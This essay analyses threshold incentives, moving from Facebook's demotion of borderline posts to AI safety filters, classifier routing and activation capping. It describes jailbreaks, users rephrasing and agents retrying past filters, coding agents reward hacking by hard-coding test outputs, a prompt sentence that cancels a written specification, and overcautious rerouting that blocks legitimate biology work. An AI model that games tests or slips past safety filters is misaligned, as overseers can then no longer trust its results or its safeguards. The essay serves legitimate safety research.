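In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a note that Facebook (2020) later sent to a Dutch working group on misinformation. He wrote that, on average, people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. His examples were revealing photos that stop short of nudity and offensive posts that fall outside the definition of hate speech. According to the company's research, this pattern appears wherever Facebook draws the line, so a hard line alone cannot solve the problem.

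If this is right, a person who wants attention does best by posting something just inside the rules. Zuckerberg's remedy was to train AI systems to recognise such borderline posts and show them to fewer people the closer they get to the line. He wanted the same approach for recommendations of groups and pages.

A hypothetical example shows why gradually reducing a post's distribution as it nears the line works differently from setting a stricter line. Suppose each post has a provocativeness score x from 0 to 1 and would get 1,000 × (1 + x) views without intervention. Facebook can remove everything above 0.8, remove everything above 0.6, or keep the line at 0.8 and reduce distribution steadily from full at 0.5 to zero at 0.8.

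| Score of the post | Views, line at 0.8 | Views, line at 0.6 | Views, line at 0.8 and reduced distribution from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 0.50 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.59 | 1,590 | 1,590 | 1,113 |
| 0.79 | 1,790 | Removed | 60 |

With either hard line, the most successful post is the one just below it. Moving the line from 0.8 to 0.6 makes that post milder, which may be worth doing, and Zuckerberg accepted that it sometimes is. But posters still do best by getting as close to the line as possible. With reduced distribution, the most successful post scores 0.5, and anything more provocative gets fewer views.

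The reduction has to be steep enough to outweigh the attraction of provocative posts. If distribution fell by only 10% between 0.5 and 0.8, a post at 0.79 would still get about 1,617 views, more than the 1,500 at 0.5, so people would still have an incentive to approach the line. A steep reduction can also cause new bunching at the score where it begins. In this example, people who want views would crowd around 0.5. Facebook would presumably want this, since those posts are well inside the rules.

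The note contains hardly any evidence that outsiders can check. Zuckerberg gave figures for other parts of Facebook's work, including that its systems found 96% of the nudity it removed before anyone reported it. But he didn't say how much engagement rises near the line, how the company measured closeness to it, how many posts were near it before and after the change, or whether people started to post milder material. Higher engagement per post gives people a motive to write more borderline posts, but it doesn't show that they did. The claim is plausible, and Facebook was in a good position to know, but it rests on the company's description of its own unpublished research.

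It also leaves two explanations open. People may simply like provocative posts, in which case the most popular permitted posts will be near the line wherever it is. Or people may enjoy seeing someone nearly break a rule, in which case a stricter line would make milder posts more exciting than before. Counting views by distance from the line cannot separate these explanations unless the company moves the line and tracks how views of unchanged posts respond.

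### From one public rule to personal settings

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later published its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, a list of the kinds of content it shows to fewer people. The change log shows how the entry on borderline content changed. The company added reductions for hostile speech in late 2021 and stopped reducing the reach of borderline posts about vaccines in June 2023. In October 2023 it removed the whole entry, explaining that it now took a personalised approach to ranking such posts. It removed fourteen more guidelines in July 2025, including those on sensationalist health content and posts by repeat offenders. The log listed no further changes as of August 2026.

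Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* sets out the policy that applied in the summer of 2026. Meta still reduces the reach of some content for everyone, but it reduces the visibility of borderline content for people who prefer not to see it. Borderline content includes sexually suggestive poses, profanity, gory images and speech close to hate speech. Zuckerberg had already written in 2018 that the reduction would be on by default, but that people should be able to choose otherwise because the posts broke no rule.

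Personal ranking weakens the original incentive. When the reduction applied to everybody, a provocative post lost views whoever its audience was. Now a person whose followers enjoy such posts may lose few views by moving closer to the line, while someone with a more cautious audience may lose many. The new approach protects users who dislike the material but does less to discourage people from producing it. Meta gives no figures in these pages for how either version affected what people posted.

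### Hard lines and graded penalties compared

In a week when a hospital misses its target, getting a patient out after 239 minutes instead of 250 saves the full $300 fine, while cutting another patient's stay from twelve hours to five saves nothing. If the hospital paid $2 for every minute beyond three hours instead, the first change would save $22 and the second $840. This charge would encourage hospitals to shorten the longest waits and give them no special reason to end a stay just before four hours. Staff could still falsify times, since every minute they removed from the record would save money.

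A hard limit has practical advantages. Everyone in the department can see when a patient is approaching four hours, and having a single clear limit may have helped prompt staff to act. It is also easier to audit than a charge that depends on the exact length of every stay. A graded penalty discourages behavior but doesn't prevent it, so Facebook kept its outright ban on content above the line.

A small scoring error near the cutoff also decides whether a post stays up or disappears under a hard line, whereas under a graded penalty the post only gains or loses some views. In 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases for some types of content. Meta also varies the reduction according to the confidence of its systems' predictions. However, a graded penalty deliberately reduces the audience for many posts that break no rule, which a hard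 line would leave alone.

The hospital study suggests that the link between score and harm matters at least as much as the shape of the penalty. An hour less in the emergency department can help a patient with sepsis, so staff who really shortened waits also lowered the danger. At the consumer-loan bank, officers could improve a rating by deleting a debt from a form, but the customer still owed the money. A provocativeness score falls between these two cases, because a writer can lower it by making a post less harmful or by changing a few words and keeping the message.

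Hospital staff watched the clock, and people on Facebook could see how many responses their posts got, so both could change what they did. Neither case therefore shows how a model would behave without information about the rule or feedback from it. A fixed chatbot behind a filter gets no such feedback, so a hard cutoff and a graded one would differ only in what reaches the user. A model in training does get feedback through its reward, much as people on Facebook can learn which posts do well without reading the rules.

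## Experiments that block outputs above a risk score

A filter leaves the model unchanged and acts on each draft after a scorer has rated it. If the score is at or below the cutoff, the user gets the draft word for word. Otherwise the system refuses, generates a new draft, or passes the request to another model.

Anthropic takes the last option with its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so could give an attacker less help.

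A developer can choose the cutoff by deciding how much harm may get through and accepting however many refusals that takes. Alternatively, the developer can decide how many refusals users will put up with and accept the harm that remains.

### Choosing a cutoff from labelled replies

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that can start from the harm. It needs a sample of replies that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. For every possible cutoff τ, each reply has a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 if the reply is harmful and the filter would let it pass, and 0 otherwise. *CORA* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents that operate a phone, gives the rule for a sample of n cases as

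τ̂ = the largest τ for which ( L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(τ) is the loss of case i and α is the highest acceptable average loss. The guarantee is then

E[ Lₙ₊₁(τ̂) ] ≤ α

The expected loss on the next unlabelled reply is at most α. *CARE* (2026) uses the same theorem to limit false statements in summaries of medical documents.

Suppose an operator labels 999 replies, finds 20 harmful ones, and wants harmful replies to get through at most 0.5% of the time. The five lowest risk scores among the harmful replies are 0.41, 0.52, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.74.

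| Cutoff | Harmful replies that pass | (Number that pass + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 0.73 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 0.74 | 5 | 0.6% |

If the operator considers cutoffs in steps of 0.01, the rule gives a cutoff of 0.73. The rule doesn't depend on how many of the 979 harmless replies score above 0.73, so the filter might refuse 3 of them or 300.

The formula adds 1 to cover the worst case, in which the next reply is harmful and gets through. An analyst who also knew the next reply's label could choose the loosest cutoff that kept the average loss over all 1,000 replies within 0.5%. Her cutoff would be at least as loose as the operator's, because the operator assumed the worst case. If nothing distinguishes the next reply from the other 999, its expected loss under her cutoff is at most 0.5%. The operator's cutoff is no looser, so the expected loss under it is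 also at most 0.5%.

The method formally assumes that the replies are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Replies that the operator samples at random from a steady stream of traffic satisfy this assumption. It may fail if the model is updated or users change what they ask. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable.

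Under mild conditions, the resulting loss is also close to the limit. For losses between 0 and 1, *ReCIRC* (2026) gives a lower bound of α − 2/(n + 1), which is 0.3% in the example. But the guarantee is an average over both the choice of the sample and the next reply, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many operators each labelled their own 999 replies, the true rate would exceed 0.5% for about 44% of them, and 0.8% for about 10%.

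The rule requires a large sample when the limit on harm is low. Even if no harmful reply in a sample of n labelled replies passes, the left side of the rule is still 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in 10,000 requires a sample of at least 9,999.

The rule also assumes that a stricter cutoff never increases the loss. That is true if the filter refuses to answer when it blocks a draft, but not necessarily if it generates another draft. A stricter cutoff might reject a harmless draft that scored 0.6 and then deliver a harmful one that the scorer had wrongly rated 0.4. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves guarantees for losses that can rise in this way. The guarantees depend on how much the risk changes when the sample gains or loses one case.

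### Several scores, each with its own fallback

A chatbot may need limits on several scores at once. In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) rank the scores by priority and give each one a threshold and a fallback. The system uses the fallback for the first score that crosses its threshold. In their examples, the system refuses if the unsafety score is high, adds a warning to the reply if the uncertainty score is high, and generates another reply if the diversity score is low.

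The "risk" that MultiRisk controls is easy to misread. It is the cost of the fallback to the company, such as the inconvenience of a refusal, and not the harm in replies that pass. For filter j, the constraint is

E[ Vⱼ · 1(filters 1 to j − 1 pass and score j exceeds its threshold) ] ≤ βⱼ

where Vⱼ is the cost of the fallback, βⱼ is its budget, and 1(…) equals one if the event happens and zero otherwise. A lower threshold triggers the fallback more often, so the algorithm makes each threshold about as strict as its budget allows. This is the second way to choose a cutoff, starting from the refusals.

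The thresholds also affect one another. If the first filter lets more replies through, the second has more to catch and its costs rise. The algorithm therefore sets the thresholds in order, choosing each later one as if the earlier ones were slightly looser than they are. Joshi and colleagues show that a simpler version without this precaution can exceed the cost budget by any amount in the worst case, although the two versions behaved almost identically in their experiment.

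The experiment used questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, and answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The first score was the average probability the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 gave to an answer involving violent crime, indiscriminate weapons or self-harm. The second covered non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third was perplexity, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the words it produces. All three filters fell back on the same one-line refusal, and the penalty for using it was how unhelpful a reward model judged it to be. Joshi and colleagues set the thresholds on 500 questions, tested them on another 500, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

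The experiment varied each budget from 10% to 50% of the highest refusal cost while holding the other two at 10%. Realised costs stayed close to the budgets throughout. In theory, with refusal costs between 0.5 and 1 and 500 calibration cases, costs can fall short of the budget by at most 0.003 for the first filter, 0.011 for the second and 0.035 for the third. However, this bound requires every refusal to have a cost above zero, and the experiment set the lowest cost to zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the close match observed for the second and third filters.

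These filters were also very strict. No refusal counts for more than the maximum, so a filter that uses up a budget of 10% of the maximum must refuse at least 10% of questions, and three such filters must refuse at least 30% between them. That may be reasonable for a dataset with many unsafe questions, but we can infer little from it about a cap meant to catch 20 replies in 10,000. The results show that a company can keep to a refusal budget, but not how much harm still gets through.

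### Limiting the average of the worst replies

Conformal risk control with losses of 0 and 1 limits how often harm gets through but not how severe it is. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to limit CVaR, here the average harm rating across the worst fraction of prompts. The paper treats human ratings as the true measure of harm and uses a machine's score as a cheap substitute that a filter can apply to every reply.

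For each prompt in the calibration sample, the model writes a set of replies and people rate all of them. For each possible cutoff, the method discards the replies whose machine score is too high and records the worst human rating among the rest. If no reply is left, the system would refuse, so the method records a zero. A stricter cutoff can only remove replies from the set, so the recorded rating never rises, which avoids the problem of unlucky redraws. The method then estimates CVaR from the highest recorded ratings across prompts and selects the loosest cutoff for which

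estimated CVaR + 1.64 × standard error ≤ α

holds both at that cutoff and at every stricter one. The factor of 1.64 gives 95% confidence that the chosen cutoff keeps the true CVaR within the limit. This is a stronger kind of promise than an average over many samples, though the confidence level is exact only as the sample becomes very large.

In use, the system draws replies until one scores below the cutoff. The proof, however, covers only a system that chooses from the original set of replies and refuses if none passes. A system that keeps drawing could give a harmful reply to a prompt that the calibration counted as a harmless refusal.

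The guarantee holds even when the machine's scores match the human ratings poorly. A poor scorer leads to a stricter cutoff, so the company has to generate more drafts or refuse more requests.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 40 replies from LLaMA 2 7B to each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for studying toxic text. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they used scores from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify instead. For the machine scorer, they used versions of Detoxify retrained on biased samples, whose rank correlation with the original ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. They set limits on CVaR from 0.15 to 0.35 for the worst half, quarter or tenth of prompts. On prompts held back for testing, CVaR stayed within the limit, and the method needed fewer drafts when the scorer agreed better with the original Detoxify.

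The experiment supports the mathematics, but it does not show that people would have found the worst replies less harmful, because no people rated them. It also defined the tail as the worst tenth of prompts, a share 50 times as large as the chatbot's 20 replies in 10,000. With a share as small as the chatbot's, only 12 of the 6,000 calibration prompts would have been left to estimate an average.

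The limits were also strict. Discarding the most toxic 10% of results would have left a CVaR of about 0.36, and discarding 20% would have left about 0.14. So even a perfect scorer would have had to remove roughly 10% to 20% of the results to meet these limits, far more than the rare extreme cases.

### What deployed filters cost ordinary users

Developers' own accounts better show how a filter affects typical behaviour. The first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which Sharma and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. They estimated the added computing cost at 23.7% by applying the cost per token to a sample of real requests.

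*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version, which again covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts with a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a risk score. If that score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. For one month from December 2025, the developers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions did not affect what users saw. Of every 10,000 requests, the probe sent about 550 to the separate classifier, and the system would have refused 5.

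The paper compares this version with three others.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Real requests refused | Serious attacks found per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
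| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The 0.05% refusal rate covers all queries, according to the paper's definition, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the rate for harmless queries. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the rate for harmless queries is probably lower. The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the older design in the new paper's comparison (0.05% against 0.073%). The 87% drop that Anthropic reports compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier study. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

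The refusal rates also depend on the cutoffs, which Cunningham and colleagues set for the first two designs so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. A stricter cutoff would have caught more attacks but also refused more ordinary users.

The saving in compute looks better supported. The probe reuses numbers the model already has to calculate. On one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic estimates the total added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage would presumably be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, such as Sonnet.

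The evidence on dangerous replies comes from testers the developers invited to attack the system. An attack counted as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries against the older design and one in about 198,000 against the final version. At the older rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The final version is probably safer, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because the questions and the testers' rewards also changed.

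A refusal rate of 0.05% also doesn't predict how often stricter filters will refuse requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the company sets its classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At launch, requests on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity went to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused or re-routed some of their test prompts. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%.

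The average refusal rate can therefore hide large differences between users. Someone who asks for recipes may never notice the filter, while a biologist may lose access to the better model for much of a working day. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives and, according to its guidance for Opus 5 and 5.5, also considers signals of how far it can trust an account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI often launches new models under tighter policies and checks outputs with a reasoning model, which is more flexible than a standard classifier but slower and more expensive to run.

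### Users who rephrase and agents that retry

The attack tests cover rare, extreme cases and the refusal rates describe typical behaviour, so neither measures whether outputs bunch below the cutoff. With a fixed model, blocking alone doesn't cause bunching, so any bunching has to come from what happens after a refusal.

In the example with 999 labelled replies, about 20 requests in 1,000 lead to a harmful draft, and the filter lets 5 through and refuses 15. Suppose all 15 users reword their requests once, and the filter also misses a quarter of the new drafts. Nearly 4 more harmful replies get through, for a total of almost 9 from the original 1,000 requests, although the guarantee allowed 5. All the extra replies score below the cutoff. The guarantee fails because second attempts come mostly from people the filter has just refused, so these attempts do not resemble the calibration sample.

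An operator could instead calibrate on whole conversations and count a loss if any reply is harmful. But the sample would have to come from users who already face the filter, since users who are never refused have no reason to rephrase. If the new cutoff changes which requests are refused, users may change their behaviour again and the operator may need a new sample.

Agents raise the same problem more often because they act many times in one task. The guarantee in *CORA* applies to each step. With a limit of 1% per step, 50-step tasks could still average one harmful action for every two tasks. An agent that responds to every block by trying a slightly different action is also resampling, even if its developers built the filter to refuse. A limit on the number of attempts may therefore matter as much as the cutoff.

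## Experiments that cap a model's internal activations

An activation cap changes what the model writes, whereas a filter only accepts or rejects a draft. Researchers have tested caps on jailbreaks and on coding agents that cheat, and in both cases the bad behaviour became much less common. There is less evidence on ordinary replies, and hardly any of it concerns whether behaviour clusters just within the limit.

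### Capping an activation and adding to it

A cap needs a direction v, scaled to length one, that corresponds to some behaviour. For an activation h, the projection p = ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h reaches along v. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, use three rules for changing h:

addition: h ← h + s · v

cap: h ← h − max(0, p − τ) · v

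floor: h ← h + max(0, τ − p) · v

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount s. A cap lowers the projection to τ if it is above τ, and a floor raises it to τ if it is below. Otherwise, both leave h unchanged. Lu and colleagues' activation capping is a floor.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the cap's cutoff is 4. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so the cap subtracts 3v and leaves (3.2, 2.6), which has a projection of 4. The activation (5, 0) has a projection of 3, so the cap doesn't change it. Addition with s = −2 turns (5, 5) into (3.8, 3.4), with a projection of 5, and (5, 0) into (3.8, −1.6), with a projection of 1. The addition therefore leaves the dangerous activation above 4 and moves the harmless one for no benefit.

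All three rules change h only along v. If the model also represents the behaviour in other directions, the rules leave that part in place, which would be a kind of substitution inside the network.

A cap clips projections, so they bunch at the cutoff whatever the model goes on to write. Later layers compute new activations from the clipped ones and can move the projection again. Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. Researchers therefore can't tell from a spike in the projections whether danger has moved below the cutoff. They have to grade the model's replies or actions to find out whether behaviour also piles up.

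### How researchers found the assistant direction

Lu and colleagues chose 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, and wrote five instructions telling a model to play each one. They paired each instruction with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role, and collected another 1,200 replies to the same questions from the model acting as the ordinary assistant. An AI judge identified the replies that fully played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from those replies for each role. Their direction is the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over all the roles the model fully played, calculated separately at every layer.

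They did this for three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and ran the capping experiments on Qwen and Llama. In all three, the direction closely matched the main way the roles differed.

The projection on this direction is only a moderately good risk score. To test it, the researchers had a model play a role in one exchange and then asked it a harmful question, using 2,750 opening exchanges and 440 harmful questions. The projection in the opening exchange correlated with the share of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the share of harmful answers also depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, so a cap on this score pulls both back by about the same amount, even though the demon gave more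 harmful answers.

### Where the cutoff sits

Constantly pushing a model towards the assistant end also reduces jailbreaks. Anthropic explains that the researchers wanted a method that intervenes less, because a constant push risks hurting the model's abilities. How much a cap intervenes depends on where the cutoff sits among ordinary activations.

Lu and colleagues took their 25th-percentile cutoff from samples that are mostly role-play. They describe 1,200 replies from the model acting as itself, no more than they generated for any single role. The cutoff therefore depends on which roles they happened to choose.

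The paper probably counts percentiles down from the assistant end. Its appendix calls a cap at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th, and because the cap is a floor, this is true only if the 1st percentile is the higher value. On this reading, about three quarters of the mixed sample lies below the 25th-percentile cutoff, which makes sense for a sample made up mostly of other characters.

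Lu and colleagues don't report what share of ordinary replies the cap affects. Because the cutoff is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, about half of them should fall below it if their projections are spread evenly around that average. The table shows what follows if the projections are normally distributed. "Beyond" means towards the dangerous end, and the last column counts untouched activations as zero.

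| Position of the cutoff | Ordinary activations changed | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations beyond the ordinary average | 2.3% | 0.01 |
| 1 standard deviation beyond it | 15.9% | 0.08 |
| At the ordinary average | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 standard deviation on the safe side of it | 84.1% | 1.08 |

The cap that Lu and colleagues chose is close to the third row, whereas a cap that acts only outside the normal range would be in or near the first. Their cap also acts on every token and at many layers. They tried bands of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at different depths. The best results came from layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

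Developers can also set a cutoff from two labelled groups of activations. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a floor that keeps a model writing coherent English about a concept instead of acting it out. The researchers recorded activations in both conditions and put the cutoff midway between the nearest tails of the two groups. Such a cutoff changes few ordinary activations if the groups are well separated, but if they overlap, it can't catch all the bad cases without also changing some good ones, wherever it is set.

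### What the cap did to harmful replies

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that cast the model as someone likely to help with a harmful request. An AI judge graded the replies, and its grades matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200. Without a cap, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. Without a jailbreak, the same harmful questions got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

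Without the cap, the jailbreaks succeed 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. If the cap cuts that rate by nearly 60%, about 26% to 35% of them still work. That is a large improvement, but a capped model under attack would still be far more dangerous than an uncapped one that nobody is attacking. The uncapped model usually gave harmful replies to these prompts, so the result does not show how the cap affects harmful replies that are already rare.

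The published conversations show some of what replaced the harmful replies. In one, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. With the cap, Qwen still accepted the role but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. In another, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, while the capped one identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These replies are safer in substance, not just in wording. But they are selected examples, and the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap switched on, so nobody could rephrase a request after an unhelpful answer.

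The judge's grades could provide a better test of bunching. They range from a refusal, through "almost enough information" for a person to act on, to enough information. If a cap mainly turned complete instructions into nearly complete ones, more replies would receive the middle grade. The headline figure shows only that the harmful share fell. A breakdown by grade, with and without the cap, would show which grades those replies received instead.

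Preliminary evidence also suggests that the cap works less well on a model whose training has gone wrong. *Assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, reports that the published caps for Qwen did not reliably remove misbehaviour from fine-tuned versions, even at the strictest setting. The researchers are not confident in this result, partly because the direction and the cutoffs came from the original model and may not fit the fine-tuned ones.

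### Capping a coding agent that cheats

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. A coding agent might detect the inputs used in its tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem. Meek and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests that no program can pass without cheating, so a pass is strong evidence of cheating. The test result doesn't depend on the projection that the cap controls, so it serves as a held-out measure of cheating.

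They had 103 recorded runs, 42 of which ended in a hack, and used 24 of these to find a direction in the model's activations. An AI judge marked the sentences in the agent's reasoning that headed towards a hack and those that rejected one. The direction is roughly the average activation for the first kind of sentence minus the average for the second. It separated the two kinds best at layer 35, so they intervened at that layer on every token of the agent's reasoning.

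The recordings also gave a reason to prefer a cap. The projection fluctuated shortly before a hack, and its maximum over the last stretch of reasoning predicted the hack better than its average did. If the danger comes in short spikes, clipping them should be enough.

Meek and colleagues compared this with two other approaches. In one, they trained a second direction to make sentences such as "I should not reward hack" more likely and the hacking sentences less likely. In the other, they left the activations alone and added a written specification to the prompt. The specification forbids tricks such as hard-coding expected outputs and requires the agent to report tests that are impossible to pass. They ran each setting 60 times on the corrupted tasks (30 tasks, twice each) and 60 times on the original versions to measure ability. The table shows selected results. "Neither" covers the remaining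 runs, including those in which the agent never submitted an answer.

| Setting | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Neither | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 23% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 25% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 73% |
| Addition of −4 | 2% | 88% | 10% | 70% |
| Trained direction, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 23% | 63% |
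| Trained direction, addition of 16 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| Written specification | 2% | 78% | 20% | 77% |

The caps clearly reduced hacking. Even allowing for the small number of runs, the 90% confidence interval for the hacking rate is 1% to 10% with the cap at −8, compared with 18% to 37% with no intervention. But the caps did no better than plain addition, and the written specification did about as well as either.

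Meek and colleagues argue that a specification is fragile. When they added a sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule against this did not apply, most of the specification's benefit disappeared. This is a real weakness, since users control their own messages. But they did not run the capped agent with the same sentence, so it is unknown whether a cap would have held up better.

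The "neither" column is the closest these experiments come to testing whether the cap removed the bad behaviour or moved it. With the cap at −8, hacks fell from 16 to 2 out of 60 runs, but honest submissions rose only from 36 to 43, so "neither" rose from 8 to 15. Some of the agents in "neither" may have run out of turns. Others may have tried to cheat and failed, which would be much closer to moving the behaviour than removing it. The increase is small enough to be chance, and it was smaller with the cap at −16. Sorting the "neither" runs by whether the agent tried to cheat would answer the question directly.

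Part of the rise in honest submissions may also come from how the researchers built the direction. Agents that decline to hack usually do so just before they submit their work, so activations on the declining side also reflect readiness to submit. Meek and colleagues point out that pushing the agent toward that side makes it more likely to submit as well as to reject a hack.

### A stronger effect and a larger footprint

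Caps are attractive mainly because they should disturb the model less than addition does. Meek and colleagues measure this disturbance as the distance an intervention moves each activation, averaged over all tokens and expressed in standard deviations of the model's normal reasoning. They found that stricter cutoffs have a stronger effect but also disturb the model more.

The advantage over addition can disappear. The average push from a cap is always at least the average projection minus the cutoff. A cap with a cutoff of −16 therefore moves activations further on average than an addition of −4 does if the agent's reasoning averages above −12. A cap this strict can act on most tokens, in which case it is a form of constant steering that pushes some tokens harder than others.

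A test outside programming showed the same tradeoff between fewer hacks and more broken answers. Meek and colleagues used 309 ordinary-language prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of tasks that a model can game, after choosing new cutoffs on 91 others. Without intervention, 42% of the answers were hacks and 4% were degenerate, meaning too garbled or broken to be useful. They retrained the direction for this dataset, and capping it at −15 cut hacks to 23%, with 3% degenerate answers. At −25, hacks fell to 18%, but degenerate answers rose to 8%. Addition along a retrained direction, a method that affects every token, did better than the stricter cap on both measures, with 12% hacks and 6% degenerate answers at one setting.

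### Whether ability survives

Lu and colleagues based their finding that capping preserved ability on 541 problems in following instructions (IFEval), 1,400 in general knowledge (MMLU Pro), 1,000 in mathematics (GSM8k) and 171 in emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). Some settings slightly raised some of the scores. This is good evidence against a large loss on such tasks, but smaller losses are possible. To compare settings, the researchers added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They also picked the best setting from the same results they report, which favours settings that scored well by chance. For comparison, switching to a faster software library alone lowered the scores by 2% to 3%.

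The coding experiment is a weaker check because, with 60 runs on each side, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about 13 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. The fall from 75% to 63% with the trained cap and the rise to 82% with the trained addition could both be noise. With the original direction, the model solved 72% to 77% of tasks under caps and 70% to 77% under additions, so there is no sign here that capping protects ability better than addition does.

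A larger study of steering by addition shows how a benchmark check can mislead. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each combination, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while protecting scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. One version of the rule allowed no benchmark score to fall by more than 3 percentage points, even on a cautious estimate. Raj then fixed the strengths and ran new tests.

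The behaviour changed about as much on new questions as before, but ability was less well preserved. Of the 55 interventions that this rule selected, 11 failed the same limit on new questions from the same three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, which the rule did not cover. The models also became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with a 6.63% rise in perplexity.

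The mathematics result is tentative because each model answered only 64 questions, and in 42 of the 56 combinations the fall could have been due to chance. The average fall is more convincing than any single case, since chance would have produced rises about as often as falls. Larger interventions also tended to do more damage. The size of the intervention had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the decline in text prediction and 0.57 with the decline in mathematics.

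Raj had chosen the steering strengths using multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote free-form answers instead, steering against hallucination slightly increased it, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4, and so did steering towards it. A few answers from one model were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit.

Raj did not test caps, so these figures don't apply to them directly. The link between size and damage gives some reason to expect less harm from a loose cap, which leaves most tokens unchanged. That argument is much weaker for a cutoff at the average of ordinary replies, or for one strict enough to affect most of an agent's reasoning. Lu and colleagues tested mathematics, so they would probably have seen the loss Raj found if it had been as large. The selection problem applies equally to caps, because a developer who tunes a cutoff on a few benchmarks learns little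 about abilities those benchmarks don't measure.

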